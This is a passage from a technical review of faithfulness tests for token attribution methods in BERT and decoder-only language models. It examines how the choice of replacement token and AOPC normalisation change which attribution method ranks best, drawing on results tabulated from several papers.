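| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Average fall, one and two words | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

Ranking A wins with removal, and ranking B wins with infill. Each is the ranking that leave-one-out produces when it uses the replacement with which that ranking wins. After two words have been replaced, both rankings give the same output for a given replacement, because they have replaced the same two words. A test that measured only the fall at 40% of the text would therefore show a tie under either replacement.

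Both results are correct. Removing "waste" shows that the classifier needs the word to be present, and infilling shows that the word adds little to what "a complete ___ of time" already implies. A ranking can be right about how much the classifier needs a word and wrong about how much the word adds to its context.

### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Gradient methods never delete a token, but some still involve a replacement. Gradient times input, which multiplies a token's gradient by its embedding, gives a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the embedding became zero. Integrated gradients requires a baseline, which for text is usually the embedding of a padding or mask token. If tokens did not interact, each token's integrated-gradients score would equal its leave-one-out score with the baseline token as the replacement. Integrated gradients would then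 have the same advantage as leave-one-out in a test that inserted that token. In a real transformer, tokens interact and the integration path changes them all together, so matching the baseline to the test's replacement token guarantees no advantage, even at the first replacement.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, used the padding token's embedding as the baseline and also used padding as the replacement in one of their three scores, but they did not test the effect of this match. They worried that the straight path from a word to the baseline passes through points far from any real word's embedding, so their method bends the path to stay close to real words. The score that used padding, log-odds, replaced the top 20% of the words. The other two were comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which they describe as removing the top words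 and keeping only the top words. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) on three sets of film reviews, and reported that their method beat ordinary integrated gradients in eight of the nine combinations.

Two years later, the same comparison came out the other way with the mask token as the baseline. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, repeated the experiments with both baselines and added a sequential method, which moves one word at a time from the baseline to its real embedding and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. The comprehensiveness scores on SST-2 were as follows, with higher values better:

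| Baseline and method | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding token, integrated gradients | 0.251 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Padding token, discretised | 0.310 | 0.249 | 0.292 |
| Padding token, sequential | 0.466 | 0.398 | 0.393 |
| Mask token, integrated gradients | 0.445 | 0.405 | 0.345 |
| Mask token, discretised | 0.384 | 0.263 | 0.287 |
| Mask token, sequential | 0.473 | 0.440 | 0.392 |

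The discretised method beats integrated gradients with the padding baseline but loses to it with the mask baseline. On comprehensiveness, the ranking reverses in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Enguehard concludes that this result undermines Sanyal and Ren's case for keeping the path close to real words. It shows at least that their finding depended on the padding token.

Whether this is a matching effect depends on what the test inserted. Enguehard refers readers to Sanyal and Ren for the details of the scores and doesn't say whether the test's token changed along with the baseline. Gradient times input has no baseline, so it should rank the words identically in both sets of results. Its comprehensiveness and sufficiency agree to within rounding in five of the nine combinations, and most of the other differences are small. But its log-odds score changes in all nine, including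 from −0.454 to −0.263 for BERT on SST-2. The most likely explanation is that the log-odds test inserted whichever token was the baseline, while comprehensiveness and sufficiency removed words throughout.

If so, the table shows a change in the attribution methods under a fixed test. Removing tokens matches neither baseline, so a match between baseline and test can't explain why integrated gradients did so much better with the mask token as its baseline. The log-odds scores can't isolate the effect of a match, because the baseline and the inserted token changed together. Separating their effects would require testing all four combinations of baseline and token. Neither paper reports that experiment, so the evidence on gradient methods is thin.

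Apart from errors in approximating the path, the sequential method produces the same ranking as leave-one-out with the mask or padding token. Enguehard notes that the scores for one word's embedding add up to the difference between the output for the original sentence and the output with that word replaced by the baseline. That difference is the word's leave-one-out score. The method then divides by a common factor, which doesn't affect the order. The guarantee at step one therefore applies when a test inserts the same token. Enguehard did not include leave-one-out in the comparison, although it would have needed only one run of the model per word, compared with 50 gradient calculations.

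But the sequential method also did well on comprehensiveness. If that test removed words, the method did well even though the test altered the text differently than the method does, which suggests that its ranking holds to some extent across replacements.

Researchers usually choose a baseline for reasons unrelated to the test. Sundararajan's original criterion for integrated gradients was that the model's output at the baseline should be near zero. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) checks this for inputs of only mask or only padding tokens. With 25 tokens, the output was 0.05 for masks and 0.80 for padding. With one token, it was about 1.4 for both, so even the mask token is not neutral in very short inputs.

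*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* and Enguehard's paper both recommend the mask token, but they object to padding for conflicting reasons. The first suggests that training may have altered the padding token's embedding, while Enguehard argues that the embedding is untrained and could lie close to some words by chance. Whether training changes the embedding depends on the model and the software.

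*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* also uses the mask token as its baseline, in a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens at any position. The paper argues that such a model learns to treat the mask token as missing information, whereas ordinary decoder-only models have no trained equivalent. It also describes the whole path from the mask token to the real word as familiar to the model, but the model was trained only on the two endpoints, not on the blends between them.

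### Whether to rank methods this way at all

Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use these tests to compare attribution methods, because nobody can establish that one replacement is the faithful one. They also object that the tests give researchers an incentive to choose the replacement that suits their own method, and that later researchers then have to compete on the same terms. Kim and colleagues had a principled reason for using infill in their test, but the choice still favoured their method.

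The removal and infill results support only the narrower conclusion that a win is weak evidence when the winning method shares the test's replacement and its rival doesn't. The evidence is especially weak in short texts with few deletions, where the guaranteed first step makes up much of the score. Comparisons can still be informative. HEDGE came last in all four of Ju and colleagues' tests that replaced important words, whether by removal or infill. If changing the replacement could produce any ranking, they would not have needed to change which words the test replaced to make HEDGE win.

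It is also an overstatement to call the test a measure of similarity to leave-one-out after the first step. In the example with "dull" and "tedious", the leave-one-out ranking loses even when the test uses the same replacement as leave-one-out, because the test removes both words together and leave-one-out removes only one at a time.

The milder practice is to run the test with several replacements and report all the results. Ju and colleagues did this in the clustering paper, citing their earlier findings as the reason. Their clustering method came first in seven of eight comparisons, which covered two datasets, two replacements and two proportions of words removed. The exception was MNLI with 20% of the words removed, where LIME led by half a point. The clustering method's lead on SST-2 is therefore more convincing than it would be with padding alone, but the order of leave-one-out and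 L-Shapley there remains unsettled.

They add that the comparison was fair because they had not introduced a new way of computing attribution scores. That argument is incomplete, because their clusters rely on existing methods that alter the text using their own replacements.

Reporting results under several replacements has limits too. Padding and removal both produce unfamiliar text, so a method that happens to pick grammatically important words could win under both. Agreement is more informative when the replacements fail in different ways, as removal and infill do, and when no method being compared uses any of them internally. Researchers should also choose the replacements before looking at the results, or they can leave out the ones under which their method loses.

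The purpose of the explanation sometimes determines which replacement to use. A developer who wants to know what the classifier will do when users leave a word out should test by removal. For single words, leave-one-out by removal measures this by definition. Someone who wants to know what a word adds to its context has a reason to prefer infill. A claim that a method is more faithful in general can't rest on either purpose, so it is weakened if the ranking reverses between the two replacements.

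## Replacement choice in decoder-only language models

Pham, Ju and their colleagues found the reversals in BERT classifiers. Most large language models today are decoder-only, which means they predict each token from the tokens before it. Users describe the task to these models in a prompt. Testers have fewer special tokens to choose from, and the output they measure may be a long answer instead of a class probability.

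### What is different for the tester

BERT was trained to fill in blanks, so it has a mask token. GPT-2 was trained only to continue text, and its only special token marks the end of a text. The Hugging Face version of GPT-2 also uses this marker as the unknown token, and developers who need padding usually use it for that too. Among other model families, Llama 3.2 has a padding token intended for fine-tuning, Gemma has separate padding, unknown and mask tokens, and Qwen2.5 uses one token for both padding and end of text.

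An end-of-text marker is a poor replacement token. Developers commonly join unrelated documents into long training sequences with the marker between them, so a model can learn that the text before a marker doesn't help predict the text after it. If a tester replaces "tedious" in "a sometimes tedious film" with the marker, the model may treat "film" as the start of a new document. The words "a sometimes" could then lose their influence too, even though the tester replaced only "tedious".

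Some tokens also receive a lot of attention regardless of the text's content. Attention weights must add up to 1, even when earlier tokens contain nothing useful for the current position, and many decoder-only models put the surplus weight on the first token. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Inserting a beginning-of-sequence token in the middle of a text could create a second sink that draws weight away from the remaining words. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) therefore avoided beginning- and end-of-sequence tokens as replacements in *Jacobian Scopes*.

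The prompt also affects the end of the curve. To classify a review with a decoder-only model, a tester might use the prompt "Classify sentiment. Text: … Sentiment:" and record the probability of the word "positive" as the next token. The test replaces only the words of the review, so the instruction remains after all of them have been replaced. The last point on the curve then reflects which label the model tends to predict from the instruction alone.

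### Removal and infill in seven models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, ran the broadest of the recent comparisons. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 500 texts from each of four English tasks: SST-2, the longer film reviews of IMDB, e-SNLI, and AG News, which sorts news articles into four topics. Their two attribution methods were gradients and attention weights averaged over all layers and heads.

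The test keeps the top 20% of tokens and replaces the other 80%, so it measures sufficiency at one point. If s is the model's score for its original prediction, then:

```
retention = [s(top tokens kept) − s(empty text)] / [s(full text) − s(empty text)]
```

A retention of 1 means that the kept tokens preserve the whole prediction, and 0 means that they do no better than an empty prompt. Because raw retention is hard to judge, Basu and Chakraborty add a matched random baseline. For every text, they draw 50 random sets with the same number of tokens, apply the same replacement around them, and compute the retention of each. The win rate is the share of these sets with lower retention than the attribution's set. Random scores would average about 50%. Basu and Chakraborty call rates below 50% "anti-faithful", 50% to 55% near random, 55% to 60% weakly faithful, and anything higher faithful.

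All the sets for one text share the same full-text and empty-text scores, so dividing by their difference doesn't change which set wins unless the model is more confident in its label with the empty prompt than with the full text. In that case the denominator is negative and, as the formula is written, an attribution wins by lowering the score.

The two replacements were removal and a form of infill that draws tokens at random from other texts in the dataset, excluding words listed as giving away the label. Unlike the infill that Kim and colleagues took from BERT, it ignores the context. In the paper's illustration, a model scores "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" at 0.78 and an empty text at 0.50, and the attribution selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". Removing the other words leaves "gorgeous seductive", which scores 0.72, for a retention of 0.79 and a win rate of 92%. Infill gives "gorgeous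 a seductive an", which scores 0.61, for a retention of 0.39 and a win rate of 68%. The infilled text contains only ordinary words, but it is no more natural than the shortened one.

The table gives the win rates for attention in per cent, with removal before the slash and infill after it. An asterisk marks pairs whose two rates fall on opposite sides of 55%, the paper's threshold for positive evidence.

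| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5B) | 60.6 / 52.4* | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 (2.6B) | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1* |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6* | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3* | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
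| Mistral (7B) | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek (7B) | 62.2 / 53.9* | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

Changing the replacement moves 5 of the 28 pairs across the threshold, and the largest gap is 44 points, for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI. Gaps that large are rare. The median is about 3 points, and 20 of the 28 are at most 6. The number of crossings also depends on the threshold, and would be three at 50% and six at 60%.

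Some of the crossings could be due to chance. The paper gives 95% confidence intervals for five win rates, with margins of error of 1.8 to 5.5 points. The crossings for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI and Llama 3.1 on IMDB are far larger than these margins, but the other three are only 6 to 8 points.

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the choice of replacement also changes which attribution method looks better. With removal, attention narrowly beats gradients, by 86.4% to 83.7%. With infill, attention drops to 42.6% while gradients barely change, at 83.4%. For the larger Llama 3.1, gradients lead on the same task under both replacements.

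On the three tasks with short texts, removal gives the higher win rate in 14 of 21 pairs. On IMDB, infill gives the higher win rate for four of the seven models, including both Llama models, where it leads by more than 20 points. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that removing most of a long review leaves badly damaged text. But the random sets are tested with the same removal, so damage alone can't explain the gap. The damage must either harm the text around the attribution's tokens more than the text around random ones, or make all the sets harder to tell apart.

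They repeated the test on sentiment data in six other languages. By the same 55% threshold, the choice of replacement changes the verdict for attention in 9 of the 39 pairs with valid results. Because of a tokeniser failure, DeepSeek produced no valid output with infill in Hindi or Chinese, so a replacement that works in one language may be unusable in another.

With removal, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method had win rates below 50% against the random baseline, a problem that raw scores would hide. Gradients accounted for 14 of the 18. In several short reviews, the gradients of Llama 3.1 gave the highest score to the word "a" rather than to adjectives such as "gorgeous". In the four examples of this kind that Basu and Chakraborty examined, the attributions were so poor that the win rate was 0% with either replacement.

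The infill may also introduce new evidence. The list of giveaway words contained no topic words for AG News, so a replacement token could come from an article on the right topic. Basu and Chakraborty estimate that this affects fewer than 0.2% of texts, but they assume four draws from a vocabulary of 50,000 equally likely tokens. A real test replaces many more tokens and draws common words more often. A direct check of 490 infilled texts found contamination in 3.7% and a 3-point difference in win rate that was not statistically significant.

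The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the replacement. Across five ways of asking GPT-2 for the sentiment of SST-2 reviews, attention's win rate ranged from 43.4% to 72.7%. Attention led gradients by 10.7 points with one prompt and trailed by 11.8 with another. The paper also reports two win rates for GPT-2's attention on French reviews, 15.8% in the main results and 49.0% in a test of how many tokens to keep, although 20% of tokens were kept in both cases. That difference is larger than nearly all the gaps between replacements, so a single pair of win rates is weak evidence about the replacement's effect.

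### Special tokens in GPT-2

Basu and Chakraborty left special tokens out of their main experiment because they found that decoder-only models give degenerate outputs on masked text. Their evidence is a small test on 100 SST-2 reviews with GPT-2:

| Replacement | Attention win rate | Gradient win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | 59.8% | 52.8% |
| Unknown token | 12.9% | 22.0% |
| Padding token | 13.4% | 21.6% |

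Attention beats gradients when tokens are removed but loses to them when tokens are replaced with either special token. However, both methods' win rates are far worse than random with both special tokens, so this reversal is not a reason to prefer gradients.

The sample is also small, at 100 reviews. If win rates on individual reviews vary as widely as they would for random scores, the standard error is about 3 points for one method's average and about 4 points for the difference between two methods. Attention's 7-point lead with removal is less than two standard errors. In the main experiment, with 500 reviews, attention led 60.6% to 56.0%.

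The two special-token rows are nearly identical, as expected if both tests inserted GPT-2's end-of-text marker. In that case, the table compares removal with only one special token. A run of these markers between the instruction and the answer could also keep the instruction from affecting the model's predictions.

Useless outputs alone should give win rates near 50%, because the outputs for the random sets would be equally useless. Ties may explain why the rates are much lower. The win rate counts only random sets that the attribution strictly beats, so if a masked text gives the same output whichever tokens remain, every comparison is a tie and the win rate is zero. The rates would then reflect how often the output did not depend on the remaining tokens, and would provide little evidence about the attributions.

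### Padding and zero embeddings

Liu and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion with a different pair of replacements. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, from 1 to 4 billion parameters, on two tasks of 1,000 passages each. In LAMBADA, the models predicted the last word of a story passage, which people can guess only from the wider context. In the other task, the models saw a German passage followed by its English translation and predicted the last word of the translation.

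The main test replaced the embeddings of the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and combined the resulting drops in the log-probability of the correct word into one AOPC score. A repeat of the test used the padding token's embedding instead and let the model attend to it.

The paper proposes three gradient methods that score a token by how strongly a small change in its embedding can affect the output. Semantic Scope measures the effect on the logit of the correct word, Fisher Scope the effect on the model's whole distribution over next words, and Temperature Scope the effect on the model's confidence. The comparison also includes integrated gradients and gradient times input. The table shows three of the twelve combinations of model and task, with the minus signs dropped so that higher is better.

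| Method | Llama 3.2 1B, translation: zeros | Padding | Gemma 3 1B, LAMBADA: zeros | Padding | Gemma 3 4B, translation: zeros | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.04 | 1.27 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 1.34 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.04 | 1.46 | 1.56 | 0.80 | 1.17 | 0.43 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.06 | 1.49 | 1.64 | 0.80 | 1.06 | 0.42 |
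| Temperature Scope | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.66 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.67 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.46 |

Liu and colleagues report that one of their methods comes first or ties for first in all twelve combinations with padding, and that the ranking of their methods against the older ones stays the same on Llama and Qwen. Their tables support both claims, but the older methods still shift relative to one another. On the translation task with Llama 3.2 1B, integrated gradients and gradient times input tie when zeros are the replacement, but integrated gradients falls well behind when padding is used.

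The Gemma results are much less stable. On translation with Gemma 3 4B, integrated gradients go from first place to a tie for last, and Temperature Scope goes from last to first. On LAMBADA with Gemma 3 1B, integrated gradients are far behind the other methods with zeros, but all five methods are within 0.01 of each other with padding. The padding test alone would therefore give no basis for choosing a method for that model.

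Integrated gradients used an all-zero baseline, which matched the zero test. This could explain why they came first on Gemma 3 4B in that test but not when the test used padding. It can't explain the result on Gemma 3 1B, where they did worst in the zero test. The match is also less exact than it was for leave-one-out, because Liu and colleagues scored each token by the length of its attribution vector instead of the sum of the vector's entries.

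They also attribute the weakness of integrated gradients in decoder-only models to the path to the baseline, which passes through inputs that are almost all zeros. In one example, the gradients at these inputs were large, dominated by attention sinks, and concentrated on the first few tokens. The final scores therefore gave too much weight to the start of the text, whatever it contained.

The agreement on Llama and Qwen is only modest evidence that the ranking is robust. Zeros and padding both put an unfamiliar vector in a position the model can still attend to, so they may fail in similar ways. For Qwen, the padding token was also the end-of-text token, a type of filler that Liu and colleagues had meant to avoid. With Qwen2.5 3B on the translation task, replacing random tokens with padding gave an AOPC of 0.45, compared with 0.20 for zeros. The ranking stayed the same despite this extra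 damage, but the comparison did not include removal or infill.

### How unusual the altered texts are

In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) compared a wider range of replacements and measured how unusual each one made the text. They used two versions of Gemma-2b, a decoder-only model with 2 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one version for each classification task and used the other, a general instruction-following model, without further training.

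Their preferred replacement is a second language model, the editor, which rewrites the selected words to change the prediction. They masked 5% to 50% of the tokens in labelled texts and trained the editor to restore the original from the masked text and the label. In the test, they mask the 10% of tokens ranked highest by the attribution and give the editor the classifier's second-ranked label. If the rewritten text doesn't flip the prediction, they mask another 10%, up to a limit of 50%. If the attribution is good, the prediction should flip with fewer tokens masked.

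They measure how unusual a text is by its negative log-likelihood under the model, which is high when the model assigns the text a low probability. They count an altered text as out of distribution if its negative log-likelihood exceeds that of 99% of the original texts, so about 1% of the originals would also exceed the limit. The ranges below cover six attribution methods on SST-2, averaged over replacing 10% to 50% of the tokens.

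| Replacement | Out of distribution, fine-tuned model | Out of distribution, instruction model |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by one of three editors | 0.4% to 2.4% | 0.7% to 10.9% |
| Removal | 0.3% to 2.3% | 19.9% to 83.8% |
| Attention masking | 0% to 0.1% | 62.6% to 80.9% |
| Mask token | 0% to 0.5% | 93.3% to 99.5% |
| Unknown token | 0.6% to 3.4% | 97.3% to 100% |

For the instruction model, the mask and unknown tokens make almost every text unusual. Gemma's vocabulary contains both, so a token can be in the vocabulary and still be an unfamiliar replacement. Attention masking also produces mostly unusual texts here, although it was one of the two best replacements for BERT in the experiments of Hase and colleagues.

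The wide range for removal matters more for comparing methods. Removing tokens selected with one of the gradient-norm methods made 19.9% of the texts unusual, compared with 83.8% for gradient times input. The test therefore looks the same for both methods but involves different amounts of unfamiliarity, and subtracting a random baseline doesn't correct for this.

An inserted unknown token is itself improbable, so it raises the measured value even if the model handles the rest of the text normally. The editors have an advantage because they are language models trained on the same datasets, and they tend to write text to which another language model assigns high probability. The fine-tuned model's low values are also ambiguous. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to changes in style. They interpret this as resilience to damaged input, but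 it could also mean that the fine-tuned model's likelihoods no longer reflect the damage.

They then checked whether the ranking of attribution methods depended on the replacement. For each of 200 texts, they ranked the methods by how many tokens had to be replaced to flip the prediction, and measured how strongly the rankings under different replacements correlated. For the fine-tuned model, all seven replacements gave similar rankings. For the instruction model, only the three editors gave closely matching rankings. Removal, attention masking and the two special tokens gave rankings that correlated weakly.

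This suggests that results from fine-tuned classifiers, including most of the work on BERT, may understate how much the replacement matters for models that people use without further training. It doesn't show that the editors' ranking is right, because all three had the same training and instructions and would probably agree even if they shared a bias.

The ranking of attribution methods also depended in places on the editor. On AG News with the instruction model, KernelSHAP, a relative of LIME, needed the fewest masked tokens with one editor (37.2%) but did worse than random selection with the other two. The editors often failed to flip the prediction. On SST-2 with the instruction model, the best attribution method led to a flip in about a third of texts, compared with about a fifth for random tokens. Texts whose prediction never flipped counted as 50% masked, which brings the methods'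 averages closer together.

An editor also inserts evidence for another label, so the test measures how easily new words in those positions can change the prediction, rather than the effect of removing the original words. A position can score well because a strong new word fits there, even if the original word mattered little.

### When the output is a long answer

A summary or a written answer has no class probability to follow. One option is to keep the original answer fixed and recompute its probability after each replacement:

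```
log P(answer | prompt) = sum over answer tokens t of
                         log P(t | prompt, earlier answer tokens)
```

Earlier answer tokens can hide the effect of a replacement. Suppose a passage names Lisbon and the answer mentions Lisbon three times. Replacing the name in the passage makes the first mention less probable, but the model can copy the second and third from the first. The average over all answer tokens would then change only slightly.

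The other option is to let the model write a new answer after the replacement and compare it with the old one. This measures what a user would notice, but a harmless paraphrase can count as a change. If the model samples its words at random, two answers can also differ even if no token was replaced.

Lan and colleagues used both kinds of measurement in their attention-masking test of Llama 3.1-8B: perplexity, which rises as the model assigns text a lower probability, and ROUGE-L, which measures how much two texts overlap in wording. The model answered 350 questions about passages averaging 169 tokens, with answers of up to 256 tokens. The researchers compared masking the least important tokens first with masking the most important first, the same comparison used to calculate the area between two deletion curves.

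On the overlap measure, where higher is better, a version of relevance propagation for transformers scored 0.323, the paper's own method 0.315, Attention Rollout 0.082 and AtMan 0.055. The order was the same on perplexity. AtMan scored lowest even though it finds important tokens by altering the attention they receive, which is nearly the same replacement the test uses. This may be because the test masked dozens of tokens together, while AtMan scores them one at a time.

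Infill is also harder with a decoder-only model, since it gives probabilities only for the next token and a gap has text on both sides. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, solve this with Bayes' rule. Their method, which scores tokens in a prompt, keeps the prompt's length and averages over every word w in the vocabulary that could fill position i:

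```
score(i) = log P(answer | prompt) − log [ sum over w of B(w) × P(answer | prompt with w at i) ]

B(w) is proportional to P(w | tokens before i) × P(tokens after i | tokens before i, w)
```

A word gets a high weight B(w) if it fits what comes before it and also makes the rest of the prompt probable. The method is closely related to Kim and colleagues' input marginalisation and has the same difficulty with predictable words. The sum includes the original word, so the score cannot exceed −log B(original word).

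This limit matters more for long answers. If another word makes each token of a 200-token answer 5% less probable, the whole answer becomes about 30,000 times less probable. When that happens for every alternative, the original word's term makes up almost the entire sum, and the score is close to −log B(original word). The score then measures how surprising the word is in the prompt and hardly depends on how much the word influenced the answer.

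Testers can also remove whole sentences of a model's written reasoning and ask for the answer again, even without access to the model's internals. Basu and Chakraborty compared raw comprehensiveness with win rates on such tests of ten commercial and open models. The two measures led to different conclusions in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of those only the raw score was favourable. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on commonsense questions, comprehensiveness was 0.95 but the win rate was 19%, because removing random steps usually did more damage. In a separate test on 50 arithmetic problems, a DeepSeek model scored 0.13 for necessity when the unit was a token and 0.80 when it was a reasoning step.

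Some researchers evaluate attributions against a list of important words instead. Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, asked GPT-4.1 to rank the words that mattered for each label and counted how many their method recovered. This needs no replacement token, but it measures plausibility against another model's rankings.

Practice still varied in 2025 and 2026. ICE and *Jacobian Scopes* each repeated their comparison of methods with a second replacement. The main results of Lan and colleagues use attention masking, and those of *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* use end-of-sequence tokens. Results from one of these tests can't be assumed to hold in another, since even zeros and padding gave conflicting results on Gemma.

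## The highest and lowest scores an input allows

An AOPC of 0.4 is hard to interpret on its own, because the highest and lowest scores that a ranking of the tokens can reach vary from text to text. They also depend on the model and the replacement token. A score of 0.4 may be the highest possible for one text and below the lowest possible for another.

Edin and colleagues demonstrate this with four small invented models. Each has four features and outputs 1.0 when all four are present. Two of the models add up weights. The other two treat the features as two pairs, worth 0.7 and 0.3.

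| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Adds weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Adds weights of 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Counts a pair if either feature is present | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| Counts a pair only if both features are present | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The worst ranking for the last model scores higher than the best ranking for the model above it. For the models that add weights, the correct attribution is the list of weights. It scores 0.75 on one model and 0.90 on the other, because the second gets most of its output from a single feature. A tester who compared the two scores would wrongly conclude that one explanation was more faithful.

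### Where the curve ends

Once every token has been replaced, their order no longer matters. The last point on the curve is therefore the same for every ranking of a text, and in a test of all N tokens it adds the same amount to every AOPC:

```
contribution of the last step = [f(x) − F_q(all tokens)] / N
```

With removal, the last input is an empty text, which for BERT means only the opening and closing tokens. With mask or padding tokens, the last input is a row of special tokens as long as the original text, so the endpoint can vary with the text's length. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* found that a row of mask tokens and a row of padding tokens can give very different outputs.

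The endpoint also affects the classes differently. Suppose a classifier gives a row of padding tokens a 0.80 probability of being positive. A positive review that starts at 0.95 then falls by 0.15 to 0.80, while a negative review that starts at 0.95 falls by 0.75 to 0.20. If both reviews have five tokens, the last step adds 0.03 to the positive review's AOPC and 0.15 to the negative review's, whatever the attribution method.

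In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) give a real example from a positive film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words". They replaced the words in order of their integrated-gradients scores until only "words" was left. The table shows the classifier's probability for the positive class, in per cent.

| Latest word replaced | Unknown token | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99.1 | 99.1 |
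| beautiful | 97.6 | 98.6 |
| images | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| solemn | 71.7 | 88.0 |
| The | 86.0 | 94.2 |
| and | 94.8 | 94.6 |

Both curves fall until the three descriptive words are gone and then climb back to about 95%. The average fall over the five steps is 9.8 points with the unknown token and 4.7 with removal. The ranking is the same in both columns, so the choice of replacement alone roughly doubles the score.

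### Normalised AOPC

Edin and colleagues rescale each score so that 0 is the worst ranking's AOPC and 1 is the best ranking's:

```
normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest AOPC) / (highest AOPC − lowest AOPC)
```

The equation in both the preprint and the version Edin and colleagues published in 2025 subtracts the highest AOPC in the numerator instead of the lowest, which would put every score between −1 and 0. The algorithm in the same paper subtracts the lowest, as above.

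Suppose an attribution method makes the same mistake on both of the models that add weights, swapping the two most important features. On the model with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, the falls are 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so AOPC is 0.725. On the other model, they are 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and AOPC is 0.775. After normalisation, the order reverses:

```
(0.725 − 0.50) / (0.75 − 0.50) = 0.90
(0.775 − 0.35) / (0.90 − 0.35) = 0.77
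```

The mistake is more serious on the second model, where the method ranked a weight of 0.2 above one of 0.7.

The exact version of the method computes AOPC for every possible ordering of the tokens. Five tokens have 120 orderings and twelve have about 479 million, so Edin and colleagues used it only on texts with up to twelve features. Many orderings share some of the same altered texts, so a program could reduce computation by storing the outputs and reusing them. Twelve tokens allow only 4,096 different sets of replaced tokens, though that number doubles with each additional token.

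For longer texts, they use beam search, which builds good orderings one token at a time:

1. Replace each token on its own and record the fall in output.
2. Keep the B orderings with the largest total fall so far, where B is the beam size.
3. Extend each of these with every token it has not yet used, and again keep the best B.
4. Continue until the orderings include every token. The best one gives the highest AOPC found.
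5. Repeat the search, keeping the smallest totals, to find the lowest.

This takes about B × N² runs of the model for an input of N tokens. To choose B, Edin and colleagues start at 1 and keep doubling it until the limits stop changing.

A narrow search can miss the best ordering when tokens interact. In the model that counts a pair if either feature is present, replacing any one feature has no effect, so a search with B = 1 has no basis for choosing its first feature. If it starts with the pair worth 0.3, it finishes with an AOPC of 0.40, although 0.60 is possible. An attribution method that found a better ordering would then have a normalised score above 1.

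The experiments covered twelve publicly available classifiers based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2, and eight attribution methods, including attention, integrated gradients, LIME and leave-one-out. The texts came from SST-2, IMDB, AG News, SNLI and Yelp, a collection of business reviews. The test and the attribution methods that needed a replacement token used the end-of-text marker for GPT-2 and the mask token for the other models. Comparing GPT-2 with the other models therefore also means comparing two replacement tokens.

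On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. To measure how much normalising changed the rankings, Edin and colleagues used Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. These are the results for the longer texts:

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
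|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalising usually changed the ranking of the models much more than the ranking of the attribution methods, the one exception being sufficiency on SNLI. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.25 means about 38% of pairs changed order, and 0.81 means about 10% did. Edin and colleagues found eleven earlier studies that compared AOPC across models, including one by Hase and colleagues, and question the conclusions of those comparisons.

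For a single text and model, normalising can't change the order of the methods, because it rescales all their scores in the same way. The order can change only in the average over many texts, where normalising gives more weight to texts with a narrow range of possible scores. Suppose method A beats B by 0.10 on a text with a range of 0.50, and B beats A by 0.03 on a text with a range of 0.05. A leads on average before normalising. Afterwards, A's lead is 0.20 and B's is 0.60, so B leads on average.

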